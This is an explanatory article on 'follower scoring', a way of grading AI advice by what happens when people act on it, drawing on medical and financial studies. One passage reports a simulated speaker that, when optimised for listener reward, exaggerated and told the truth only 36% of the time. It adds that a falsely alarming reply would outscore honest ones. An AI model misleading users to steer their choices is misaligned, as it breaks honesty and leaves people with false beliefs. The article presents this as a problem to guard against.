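# Scoring AI Advice by What Happens When Someone Follows It

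## What it means to score advice by its consequences

Follower scoring is a method for evaluating AI models that give advice. An evaluator works out what a person would do after reading a model's reply, estimates how those actions would turn out, and grades the reply on the result. This person, called the follower, may be a real user, a simulated one, or one whose behaviour the evaluator assumes. Researchers have taken the method furthest in medicine and finance, where they can often roughly estimate the harm from a wrong decision.

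Advice is scored by its consequences because it helps or harms people only through what the reader does next. A language model's answer to a question about chest pain or a pension affects someone's health or savings only if the reader acts on it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing a personal matter such as their health with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 75% reported following its advice, but it did not improve their well-being.

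A reply can be accurate, complete and well liked, and still lead its reader to a bad decision. Suppose someone asks how to get an abusive partner out of their phone. "Change your passwords" is technically correct, but the partner may notice the change and retaliate, or the change may wipe out evidence the person needs later. Researchers on *When AI gives advice, correct is not enough*, a New York University project on AI advice about security and abuse, want evaluators to focus on the question "What happens if the user actually follows this advice?" In the project's two studies, experts graded model replies to 900 security questions from ordinary users and to real questions about technology-facilitated abuse. Follower scoring replaces that expert judgement with a calculation of what happens when someone follows the advice.

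### Three ways to grade a reply

The simplest way to grade advice is to ask people how good it seems. In *When AI Gives Advice*, for example, experts compared top-voted advice on Reddit with advice from language models. They ranked the models' advice higher overall, as well as on effectiveness, warmth and whether they would seek advice from the same source again. Such ratings are easy to collect and reflect qualities that are hard to write down. But people give them before seeing what happens when someone follows the advice. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that training chatbots on user ratings can raise users' satisfaction while reducing their actual benefit.

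An evaluator can instead score the reply against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "mentions the warning signs of a heart attack". This score does not depend on what the reader does after reading the reply.

Follower scoring judges advice by what happens when someone acts on it. It differs less from expert rating than it seems to, because an expert who marks a reply as "effective" is already guessing at its consequences. In follower scoring, the expert splits that guess into what the reader will do and how it will turn out, so that someone else can check each part separately.

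### The formula

In words, the follower score of a text is the sum, over all the actions open to the follower, of the probability that the follower takes the action after reading the text times the expected value of the action's consequences, minus a baseline. In symbols:

F(t) = Σₐ P(a | t) · V(a) − B

Here t is the text of the reply and a is one of the actions the follower might take. The set of actions has to cover everything a follower might plausibly do, including doing nothing.

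P(a | t) is the probability that the follower takes action a after reading t. Every aspect of the wording affects the score through this probability, including length, order, tone and how convincing the reasons are. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which Landes and colleagues varied how well AI systems justified their moral advice, and people seldom adopted the badly justified advice. A correct recommendation with a poor argument can therefore score low.

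V(a) is the expected value of taking action a. The evaluator lists the possible states of the world, s, works out how good or bad the action would be in each, U(a, s), and averages these values by probability: V(a) = Σₛ P(s) · U(a, s). The probabilities are the evaluator's own best estimates, so they stay the same even if a reply understates a danger. V(a) does not depend on t, so if a reply changes how someone carries out an action, say by getting them to call an ambulance instead of driving themselves, the evaluator has to count those as two different actions.

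B is the baseline, the score of some stated alternative to the advice. The usual choice is the do-nothing baseline, the score of a follower who takes no action. Subtracting B lets the evaluator see whether a reply helped, though it doesn't change which of two replies to the same question scores higher.

### A worked example

Someone has chest pain, and the chance of a heart attack with these symptoms is 5%. Waiting at home does 100 units of harm if it is a heart attack and none if it isn't. Going to hospital removes the danger but does 1 unit of harm either way, through the time, money and worry involved. All the numbers are invented.

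Going is then worth −1. Waiting is worth 0.05 × (−100) = −5.

Suppose a short reply says that chest pain can be a heart attack and tells the reader to go to hospital now. A longer reply gives the same advice, then adds three accurate paragraphs on muscle strain, acid reflux and anxiety, and correctly notes that most chest pain is harmless. 90% of readers go to hospital after the short reply, but only 40% go after the longer one, because many find a harmless explanation that seems to fit. Before any baseline is applied, the short reply scores 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−5) = −1.4, and the longer reply scores 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × (−5) = −3.4.

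| | Share who go | Score with no baseline | Score against the do-nothing baseline (−5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reply | 90% | −1.4 | +3.6 |
| Fuller reply | 40% | −3.4 | +1.6 |
| Everyone goes | 100% | −1.0 | +4.0 |

A doctor grading the two texts for completeness would prefer the fuller one, and many patients might too, but its follower score is two units lower.

Both replies score better than doing nothing, but that may be too low a baseline. Suppose 70% of people with this pain would have gone to hospital without asking anyone. The average score without advice is then −2.2. Compared with that, the fuller reply did harm (−1.2), while the short one still helped (+0.8).

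The ranking also depends on the medical numbers. Going is the better choice whenever the chance of a heart attack is above 1%, which is the loss from going divided by the loss it prevents. If the true chance were 0.5%, waiting would be worth −0.5, the short reply would score −0.95 and the fuller one −0.7, so the order would flip. An evaluator who gets the risk wrong by a factor of ten can therefore reward the worse reply.

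### Where the idea comes from

Statisticians and economists valued information by its use in decisions long before language models existed. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, studied when one source of information is better than another. An "experiment" here is anything whose result depends on the state of the world, such as a blood test. A decision maker sees the result and picks an action, whose loss depends on the true state. Following earlier work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, Blackwell called one experiment more informative than a second if, whatever actions are available, a decision maker who has the first can achieve any expected losses that the second allows. He also proved that this holds if someone could imitate the second experiment's results by adding random noise to the first's.

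Communication engineers measured information by probabilities alone. In a 1966 passage quoted in *Economics of Information Systems* (Marschak, 1969), the engineer Ronald Howard pointed out that, by this measure, losing everything on the stock market and eating whale steak for dinner carry the same information if they are equally likely. Howard thought no measure based only on probabilities could explain why uncertainty matters to someone making a decision. In decision theory, a piece of information is worth what it adds to the expected value of the decision, and a rational person would pay at most that much for it beforehand.

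Blackwell's theory assumes a decision maker who uses whatever information arrives in the best possible way. For that person, the fuller reply in the chest-pain example is at least as good as the short one, because it contains everything in the short one and the extra paragraphs can be ignored. A worried person reading a phone at two in the morning may not use the reply so well, which is why the example seems to break the theory. Follower scoring keeps the decision theorists' way of valuing actions but replaces their ideal user with a follower who may misread, skim or take comfort in the wrong sentence. Most of the method's difficulty comes from this replacement, because the theory covers only how an ideal user behaves, and a real follower's behavior has to be learned from evidence.

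Weather forecasters recognized early that accuracy and usefulness differ. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) separates a forecast's quality, or how well it matches the weather that follows, from its value, or how much it benefits people who use it to make decisions. The two can differ widely. In a chart by Liljas and Murphy, reprinted by the publisher Tudor Rose, snowstorm forecasts for road maintenance score 0.725 for quality but only 0.360 for value, where 0 means knowing only the local climate and 1 means having perfect information. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the rule that produced the 1% threshold above, which is that precautions are worth taking when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss.

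In medicine, decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, judges diagnostic tests by the treatment decisions they lead to. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses a hypothetical prostate test that catches 40% of high-grade cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men, in a group where 10% have such a cancer. For every 100 men, the test finds 4 cancers and leads to 9 unnecessary biopsies. If a doctor thinks missing a cancer is nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy, those 9 biopsies offset the benefit of finding one cancer, leaving a net benefit of 3. Biopsying everyone finds 10 cancers but leads to 90 unnecessary biopsies, so its net benefit is zero, the same as biopsying nobody. These two policies serve as baselines for the test.

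Vickers and colleagues also show that discrimination, a standard measure of accuracy, can miss a dangerous fault. If every risk a model predicts were divided by ten, the model would still rank patients in the same order, so its discrimination score would not change. But a man whose real risk is 40% would be told it is 4%, and he would turn down the biopsy.

### Scoring words by the listener's choices

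Research on why people say what they say shows how to extend this kind of scoring from numbers, such as forecasts and test results, to advice, which is language. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) models a speaker who picks the sentence that gives the listener the highest expected reward. This expected reward is the follower score without the baseline. The calculation multiplies each option's reward by the probability that the listener chooses that option after hearing the sentence, then adds up the results.

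The test was a simulated game in which a listener chooses one of three objects whose value depends on colour and shape. A speaker who knows the values may send one message, such as "blue is worth −2", which need not be true. When the speaker cared only about giving the listener true beliefs, the listener earned 0.539 on average. When the speaker maximised the listener's reward, the listener earned 1.28, though the speaker told the truth only 36% of the time. Exaggeration increased the listener's reward but also left the listener with false beliefs. Relying on those beliefs across other sets of objects, the listener earned 0.522, slightly less than with honest messages.

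In the chest-pain case, too, a reply that falsely announced "you are having a heart attack" and sent 99% of readers to hospital would score −1.04, better than either honest reply. Anyone who finds that unacceptable can either require truthfulness separately, as a condition the reply must meet before it is scored, or count more of the follower's decisions in the score. When Sumers and colleagues had the speaker choose a message with all nine objects in view, its messages were true 53% of the time and the listener's reward across different sets of objects rose to 0.949. This helped a good deal but did not make the speaker reliably honest.

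The number of decisions a score covers also affects which kind of advice does well. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares instructions ("pick that mushroom") with descriptions ("green ones are tasty"). In its simulations, instructions were most useful when the listener faced a single known choice, and a speaker planning for more than two choices used only descriptions. A score that counts only tonight's decision will undervalue a sentence that teaches the reader to recognise a heart attack next year.

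People seem to care about both truth and usefulness. *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which speakers considered both the accuracy of the listener's beliefs and the quality of the listener's choices, and traded one off against the other when they conflicted. A follower score on its own leaves out the accuracy of the listener's beliefs.

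### What an evaluator has to do

The chest-pain example came with its numbers ready-made. With a real reply the evaluator has to produce them:

1. Choose the follower whose behaviour the score assumes.
2. List the actions open to that follower, finely enough to separate outcomes that matter.
3. Turn the reply into an action, or a spread of probabilities over actions. The rule for doing this is the mapping, and the person or model that carries it out is the extractor.
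4. Estimate the consequences of each action and put them on one scale.
5. Choose a baseline, then compute the score.
6. Have several raters do the judging independently, measure how far they agree, and decide what to do where they don't.

For the last step, the simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the percentage of cases in which raters give the same label, but raters who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) defines it as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so two raters who agree on 80% of replies when chance alone would give 50% have a kappa of 0.6. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels and labels that have an order, such as "today", "this week" and "no need". High agreement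 shows that raters read the reply the same way, but two doctors can agree that a text tells the patient to go to hospital even when most patients who read it stay at home.

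## Choosing whose behaviour the score assumes

The same reply can send one reader to hospital and another back to bed, so a follower score means little until the evaluator says who the follower is. There are four main choices:

- A literal follower does exactly what the reply says and nothing else.
- An ideal reader treats the text as evidence and makes the best decision it allows.
- A simulated user is a language model playing the part of someone who wants advice.
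- Real people read the reply or talk to the model, and the evaluator records what they choose.

A typical follower acts as ordinary users do on average, mistakes included. Evaluators estimate this behaviour using simulated users and real people.

### Literal followers and ideal readers

Scoring takes little work if the evaluator assumes that people follow advice literally, because the evaluator only has to work out what the reply recommends. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) in effect makes this assumption. Its researchers collected 960 responses from OpenAI's consumer health tool to 60 written cases and graded the level of care that each response recommended, but no patient read the responses. A test like this checks the content of advice but can't detect advice that people misunderstand or ignore.

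The ideal reader is the decision maker in Blackwell's theory, and a score that assumes this reader measures how much useful information a text contains. Padding doesn't lower the score, and neither does a bad recommendation if the text also contains the facts that show it is bad. Scoring with an ideal reader is harder than scoring with a literal one, because someone has to work out what a perfectly rational person would conclude from each text.

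To see how far the scores can differ, add a third reply to the chest-pain example. It correctly gives the risk of a heart attack and the danger of waiting, then advises waiting until morning. Suppose 30% of typical readers go to hospital anyway. Before any baseline, the scores are:

| | Literal follower | Ideal reader | Typical follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reply | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| Fuller reply | −1.0 | −1.0 | −3.4 |
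| Right facts, wrong advice | −5.0 | −1.0 | −3.8 |

All three replies get the same score if the evaluator assumes an ideal reader, and assuming a literal follower reveals only the wrong advice. The literal score minus the typical score roughly measures how much poor communication lowers the score, which is 0.4 for the short reply and 2.4 for the fuller one. Typical readers do better than the literal follower with the third reply because some of them ignore the bad advice. An evaluator who calculates both the literal and typical scores can see whether a reply needs a better recommendation or better wording.

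### What real people did with medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK to find out what people really do with a model's advice, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

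The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions behind the choice. Each group produced 600 responses.

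When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases on average and named at least one relevant condition in 94.9%. People using the same models chose the right action in fewer than 44.2% of cases and named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

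So someone who followed the models' own answers exactly would have done better than the people who talked to the models. The difference was clear for GPT-4o and Command R+, but not statistically significant for Llama 3, which was right only 48.8% of the time on its own. Even someone who followed the answers exactly would have chosen the wrong level of care in over 40% of cases.

Bean and colleagues also found that information was first lost before the models gave any useful advice. When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 91% to 99% of cases, but in conversation with participants they mentioned one in only 66% to 73%. In a sample of 30 transcripts, 16 people began with only part of the relevant information, and 7 of them mentioned more symptoms later.

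About half of what remained then disappeared between the conversation and the participant's answer. On average the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

Small differences in what people typed could also change the advice greatly. Two participants described symptoms of the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in similar words. It advised one to lie down in a dark room. It advised the other, who also mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, to seek emergency care.

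These losses show a gap in the formula for the follower score, which starts from a finished reply and so misses whatever went wrong while the user was describing the problem. When a good answer depends on details that the user has to supply, the evaluator must score whole conversations, using a follower who both asks the question and reads the answer.

### What experiments with people leave out

Experiments with real people can reveal problems that no one thought to put into a model of the user, but they are slow. The Oxford trial finished collecting data in October 2024, and the paper came out 16 months later, when the models it tested were old. The participants' fees came to only about £2,900.

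The participants were also acting out a written case. They weren't in pain, risked nothing by choosing wrongly, and picked an option from a list instead of actually seeking care. This weakness is common in the field. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (2026), a review, found that experiments on trust in chatbots' medical advice mostly measured what people intended to do, and few observed whether they followed the advice or sought care.

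Real people who follow advice also differ widely from one another. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) reports a trial with 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. These students had several years of medical training, which may have helped them describe the cases properly and judge the model's answers.

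Training doesn't always protect people, though. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* (2026) reports a small trial of student teams handling simulated emergencies. Teams with access to a language model were no faster or more accurate than teams without it, and in 3 of the 18 scenarios every assisted team chose the wrong answer. The assisted teams often left decisions to the model. People who do that behave much like literal followers, so the content of the advice matters most for them.

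### Whether newer models change the result

The Oxford trial tested models from 2024, so its results may not apply to newer ones. One of the trial's researchers says in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that triage studies with newer versions suggest the same problems remain. Other recent studies suggest that at least one of the problems can be fixed.

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) at Google studied 13,917 people who described their own symptoms to an AI agent in the Fitbit app. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the agent. One let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were about 28% more accurate on average. Whether the agent used standard medical questions or chose its own made no significant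 difference.

Breda and colleagues also asked clinicians to suggest diagnoses from the same transcripts for 517 people who reported a diagnosis from a health professional. The agent's top five suggestions were more likely than the clinicians' to include the right diagnosis (odds ratio 2.56). Interviewing users apparently lets a model collect much of the information they would otherwise leave out.

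But the study graded the agent's list, so it doesn't show what people concluded from it or did next. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) has the same limitation. In it, 100 patients talked to Google's medical system AMIE before an urgent care appointment, and the system's list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. In the Oxford trial, about half of the model's correct suggestions were lost after it made them, and neither of these studies tests for that.

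Two other trials do measure the user's own answer. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* lists one, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, as completed. According to Syfrah, participants first answered a diagnosis and triage question unaided, which gave each of them a baseline, then answered again after using either a search engine or the DeepSeek V3 or R1 model. Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* describes a trial at Lahore University of Management Sciences that compares an ordinary chat interface with a structured one. The researchers designed the structured version to address both problems in the Oxford trial, incomplete symptom descriptions and poor interpretation of the advice.

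### Letting a model play the user

Simulated users could give a test the realism of a conversation at a much lower cost than recruiting people. An evaluator can run thousands of them overnight and repeat the test whenever a new model comes out.

Bean and colleagues tested this shortcut on their own trial. They told GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models, for 300 conversations in all. The simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, compared with about 43% for real people. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% for real people. Their choices also varied much less: in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

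The simulation also predicted poorly which scenarios people would find hard. If it had predicted this perfectly, a ten-point rise in simulated patients' scores from one scenario to another would have matched a ten-point rise in real people's scores. For the course of action, the actual rise was 3.3 points with GPT-4o, 3.1 with Llama 3 and 2.0 with Command R+. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model, and the simulated patients' all-or-nothing scores would shrink them somewhat even if the simulation had put the scenarios in the right order. Still, the simulation made the models look much more helpful than they were.

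One reason may be that simulated users are too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks from a benchmark for AI agents. The simulated users consistently gave more positive feedback. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) quotes that study's conclusion that simulated users create an "easy mode" that inflates agents' success rates. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* also found that, outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not consistently more faithful to real users.

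Simulated people can also know too much. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) cites an earlier study by Aher and colleagues that found a "hyper-accuracy distortion", in which simulated participants answer more accurately than people do. This is a serious flaw when the simulated follower is supposed to misread things.

Some promising methods make simulated users more realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes simulators that Naous and colleagues trained on real conversations between people and AI assistants. Assistants scored substantially lower when tested with these more realistic users. *The Average Patient* (2026) found that simulated psychiatric patients tend to answer like an average patient, and that neither larger models nor changes to the prompt made them as varied as real people. Giving the model a real person's symptom profile and asking it only to put the profile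 into words restored half to two thirds of the missing variation in interviews.

*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) found that virtual patients reproduced the clinical content of human actors' answers fairly well but differed in conversational style and emotional expression. Follower scoring depends most on whether simulated users make the same decisions as real ones, so sounding like a patient is not enough. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* similarly criticises earlier work for mostly comparing how simulated users and human role-players communicate. In the chest-pain example, an evaluator would want to show the same replies to real and simulated readers and check that similar shares choose hospital. Without such a check, simulated users are better for finding faults in a model than for estimating how much its advice helps.

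### The same reply can be safe for one user and harmful for another

So far the typical follower has been an average over everyone who might ask. Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues show in *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* that such an average can hide risks to particular people. In one of their examples, a model answered the question "How can I get in shape for a big event?" with sensible advice to keep a moderate calorie deficit, exercise regularly and lose at most one or two pounds a week. This is safe for a healthy 27-year-old runner with a supportive family, but it could be dangerous for a 17-year-old with few friends who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

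To measure the problem, the researchers wrote 48 questions about health and money, based on Reddit posts, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability, using factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. A judge model, OpenAI's o3, then rated each reply from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without any profile and again for particular users. The models giving the advice never saw the profiles.

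The table gives the range of average scores across the three models.

| What the judge model knew | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 5.0–5.1 | 4.6–5.0 |
| User with low vulnerability | 5.1–5.4 | 5.4–5.8 |
| User with medium vulnerability | 4.0–4.5 | 4.4–4.9 |
| User with high vulnerability | 2.8–3.0 | 2.9–3.2 |

Without a user profile, the judge model gave the advice about the same safety score as it did for the less vulnerable users. It scored the same replies about two points lower for the most vulnerable users.

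*Safe for Whom?*, the published version by Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, also describes a second experiment, which tested whether users could close the gap by telling the model more about themselves. The researchers added one, three or five personal details to each question. They chose the details either by asking professionals which mattered most for safe advice or by asking regular users of language models which they would be most likely to mention. The two groups largely agreed. With more details, scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, but a gap of about one point remained.

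The exact numbers may be imprecise. Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge model against human experts, and the profiles are not a representative sample of users. The judge model's instructions also gave "recommending high-risk action to highly vulnerable person" as an example of a very high likelihood of harm, which may have lowered the scores for vulnerable users.

These are also not follower scores in the full sense. The judge model estimated how likely and how severe the harm would be, but its instructions let it add a point for good safeguards in the text, whether or not the user would heed them. The scale also has no baseline for getting no reply, so a reply that scores 3 might still leave a vulnerable person with no access to a doctor or financial adviser better off than no reply would.

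### Reporting scores by group

An average score can look good even when a minority of users come to harm. GPT-5's health advice scored 5.4 for users with low vulnerability and 3.0 for those with high vulnerability. If 90% of users had low vulnerability and 10% had high vulnerability, the average would be about 5.2, slightly better than the 5.1 it scored when the judge model had no information about the user.

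An average can also favour the more harmful of two replies. Suppose one reply leaves 90% of users 2 units better off and the other 10% 8 units worse off, while another leaves everyone 0.8 units better off. The first has the higher average, 1.0 against 0.8. An evaluator who publishes only the average takes a position on the moral question of whether a small gain for many people justifies a large loss for a few.

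A better report gives the score for each group, along with the group's share of users and the number of people the score is based on. Each group needs its own baseline, because people differ in what they would have done without the advice. The evaluator should choose the groups before seeing the results, because if people are divided up in enough ways, some group will look harmed by chance. Readers can then apply their own rule, such as rejecting any model that leaves any group worse off.

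This kind of reporting needs large samples. In an experiment the size of the Oxford trial, with 600 responses per model, a success rate of 43% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. For a group that makes up a tenth of participants, the margin is about 13 points, so only a very large difference would be detectable. An evaluator who cares about a small group has to recruit extra people from it.

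Simulated users could fill the gap, but they seem to be weakest at reproducing differences between groups of people. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites work by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in published psychology experiments but only 46% to 63% of the interaction effects. A main effect is a difference that holds on average, while an interaction effect depends on something else, such as which group a person belongs to. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also reports earlier findings that tests with simulated users obscure differences between demographic groups.

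### Checking whether the ranking survives a change of follower

Many evaluations exist to help someone choose between models, and the best model for one follower may not be the best for another. The Oxford trial gives an example:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model names a relevant condition, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
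| Average number of relevant conditions the participant lists (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |

Command R+ ranked last when it was given the full scenario, first in conversation, and last again in what participants took away from the conversation. The margins of error overlap, so some of this may be chance. GPT-4o beat Llama 3 by 16 points at choosing the course of action when the models worked alone, but neither model's users did significantly better at this than the control group.

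Anyone who publishes a follower score should therefore describe the follower precisely. "Typical user" is too vague. Readers can tell what the score covers from a description such as "UK adults acting out a written case, who chose one of five levels of care after an open conversation with the model". If a language model played the user, readers also need to know which model it was and what instructions it had.

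The evaluator should then score the same models with at least one other follower to see whether their ranking changes. A literal follower and a small sample of real people make a good pair, because the literal follower tests only the content of the advice, while real people also test how well it is communicated. Repeating the comparison on random subsets of the questions shows whether a change in ranking is more than noise. If the ranking holds, the follower that is easier to run is probably good enough for choosing between these models, though its scores may still exaggerate how much the models help. If the ranking changes, the evaluator should publish both rankings and base the choice on the follower most like the model's intended users.

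## Turning a written reply into an action

After an evaluator chooses a follower, someone has to decide what that follower would do after reading the reply. This step, called the mapping, is easy when the reply ends with "call an ambulance now", but much harder when the reply is a page of ranges, options and warnings, which is what people often get when they ask a language model about money.

*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete example of mapping replies to actions. The study turned replies about spending and investing into dollar amounts, then simulated the results of following the advice throughout adult life.

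### From a question to a lifetime of choices

The researchers asked about 1,000 US adults to write to an AI model for financial advice. Each person described their situation and asked how much to spend over the coming year and how to divide their savings between stocks and safer options. After screening, 952 sets of questions remained. They averaged 97 words, and fewer than half mentioned a dollar amount.

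The simulation follows 1,000 imaginary people from age 22, when they have no savings, to age 89 at the latest. It repeats the same steps for each of them every year:

1. The program picks a question written by a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the respondent's figures with the simulated person's.
2. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answers in at most 200 words.
3. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, acts as the extractor. It follows written rules to convert the answer into an amount to spend and amounts to put into, or take out of, four kinds of asset: safe ones such as cash and bonds, diversified stock funds, individual stocks, and other risky assets such as gold and cryptocurrency.
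4. The program draws random events, such as a pay rise, a job loss or a fall in the stock market, and works out what the person has at the start of the next year.

GPT-5.2 has no memory of its earlier advice. Only the simulated person's circumstances carry over from one year to the next.

### One reply, three amounts

The March 2026 version of the paper shows these steps for a 22-year-old who earns $29,480 and has no savings. The question came from a 23-year-old earning about $30,000 who asked what to spend and how to start investing fairly safely.

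GPT-5.2 recommended starting an emergency fund with $1,000, then building it to three to six months of essential expenses. It suggested 55–70% for needs, 5–15% for wants and 15–30% for saving and investing, and added that "even $50–$200/mo is fine". It suggested investing in a fund that covers the whole stock market or in a target-date fund, which moves from stocks to bonds as retirement approaches.

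The extractor took the midpoint of 15–30%, which is 22.5%, and so arrived at $6,633 of saving. It put $1,000 of this into safe assets and $5,633 into stock funds, which left $22,847 to spend. But a careful reader could get very different amounts from the same reply:

| Reading of the reply | Calculation | Saved in the year |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the suggested saving rate | 22.5% of $29,480 | $6,633 |
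| Midpoint of the monthly amount | $125 × 12 | $1,500 |
| Whatever the suggested spending leaves | 27.5% of $29,480 | $8,107 |

The saving rate and the spending shares give different answers because the midpoints of GPT-5.2's three ranges add up to only 95% of income. The extractor counted the missing 5% as spending, while the last reading counts it as saving.

The monthly amount in GPT-5.2's reply was probably meant to reassure someone who can't manage 15%. But a reader on a low income might well choose it, and so would an extractor following the researchers' rules. Under those rules, printed in an appendix, the extractor should use annual dollar amounts first, then monthly ones, and percentages of income only if there are neither. Applied strictly, they give $1,500. GPT-5 Mini used the percentage anyway, which was probably the better reading, but the written rules therefore did not determine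 the answer.

The choice of reading matters a lot over a working life. If this person saved the same amount every year until 65 and earned 2% a year, the study's assumed return on safe assets, they would have about $101,000, $445,000 or $544,000 before tax, depending on the reading.

The question didn't say whether the income of $29,480 was before or after tax. The study's budget uses income after tax, and the example's spending and saving add up to exactly $29,480, so the simulation treats that figure as take-home pay. GPT-5.2 took it for gross pay, so it was advising someone slightly poorer than the simulated person.

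### Longer rules still leave room for error

In the July 2026 version of the paper, Choukhmane and colleagues use a much fuller set of rules. The extractor counts a number only if the reply ties it to an action such as spending, saving or selling. Debt payments count as spending. The extractor applies percentages to after-tax income unless the reply refers to wealth or a portfolio. If the reply contains conflicting instructions, the extractor chooses dollar amounts over percentages. If that doesn't resolve the conflict, it uses the instruction in the reply's summary or, if there isn't one, the last instruction mentioned.

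Such rules can change the answer substantially. Under one rule, the extractor fills an emergency fund before investing and measures the fund in months of income. For the 22-year-old, 4.5 months of income, the midpoint of three to six, is $11,055. That is more than the $6,633 saved in a year, so the whole year's saving could go into cash, whereas the March extraction put 85% of it into stocks.

The July version has a new worked example, a 26-year-old who earns $68,810 before tax and $62,223 after. The question came from someone who struggled to justify spending and wanted to go out more without sacrificing their savings. GPT-5.2 suggested investing 15–25% of gross pay and moving $300–$600 a month into a "FUN" account to spend on enjoyment.

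The extractor put $12,445 into stock funds, which is 20% of after-tax pay. GPT-5.2's reply had specified 20% of gross pay, or $13,762. The extractor also put $5,400 into safe assets, which equals a year of the "FUN" transfers at their midpoint of $450 a month. If the number came from there, the extractor treated money meant for going out as savings, the opposite of what GPT-5.2 had advised.

There may be an innocent explanation, since topping up this person's emergency fund to 4.5 months of income would take $5,396, almost the same amount. The output doesn't show which sentence the extractor relied on. An evaluator can avoid this problem by making the extractor quote the text it used for each amount.

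### What happened to the people who followed the advice

The researchers compared the results with life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of how people should spread spending and investment risk over their lives. Under this theory, people should keep a buffer against bad luck, own a broad mix of stocks, and hold a smaller share of their money in stocks later in life.

The advice did well on these broad points. A third of the survey respondents owned no stocks, but nearly everyone in the simulation came to own them, and the share of wealth they held in stocks fell after about age 45. In every age group, more than 20% of respondents had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, while virtually everyone in the simulation had more than that by age 30.

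Much of this improvement came from following the advice year after year. When the researchers applied it once to each respondent's own finances, the share who owned stocks rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

The advice was poor for simulated people who lost their jobs. Their income fell by about half, and they followed the advice by cutting their spending by a similar proportion, even though they had plenty of savings. In the life-cycle model, spending hardly falls after a job loss because people live partly on their savings. When the researchers wrote their own, more detailed question listing the person's full finances, the advice led to a smaller cut and a faster recovery.

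Choukhmane and colleagues also ran the simulation with questions from one group of respondents at a time, keeping the random events the same. By age 60, the groups had built up different amounts of wealth:

| Questions written by | Compared with | Wealth at 60 | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who missed at least one of five financial literacy questions | People who got all five right | $46,000 (4.1%) lower | Less in stocks |
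| People who hadn't used AI for financial advice | People who had | $100,000 (5.7%) lower | Less saving |
| Women | Men | $60,000 (4.1%) lower | Less in stocks |

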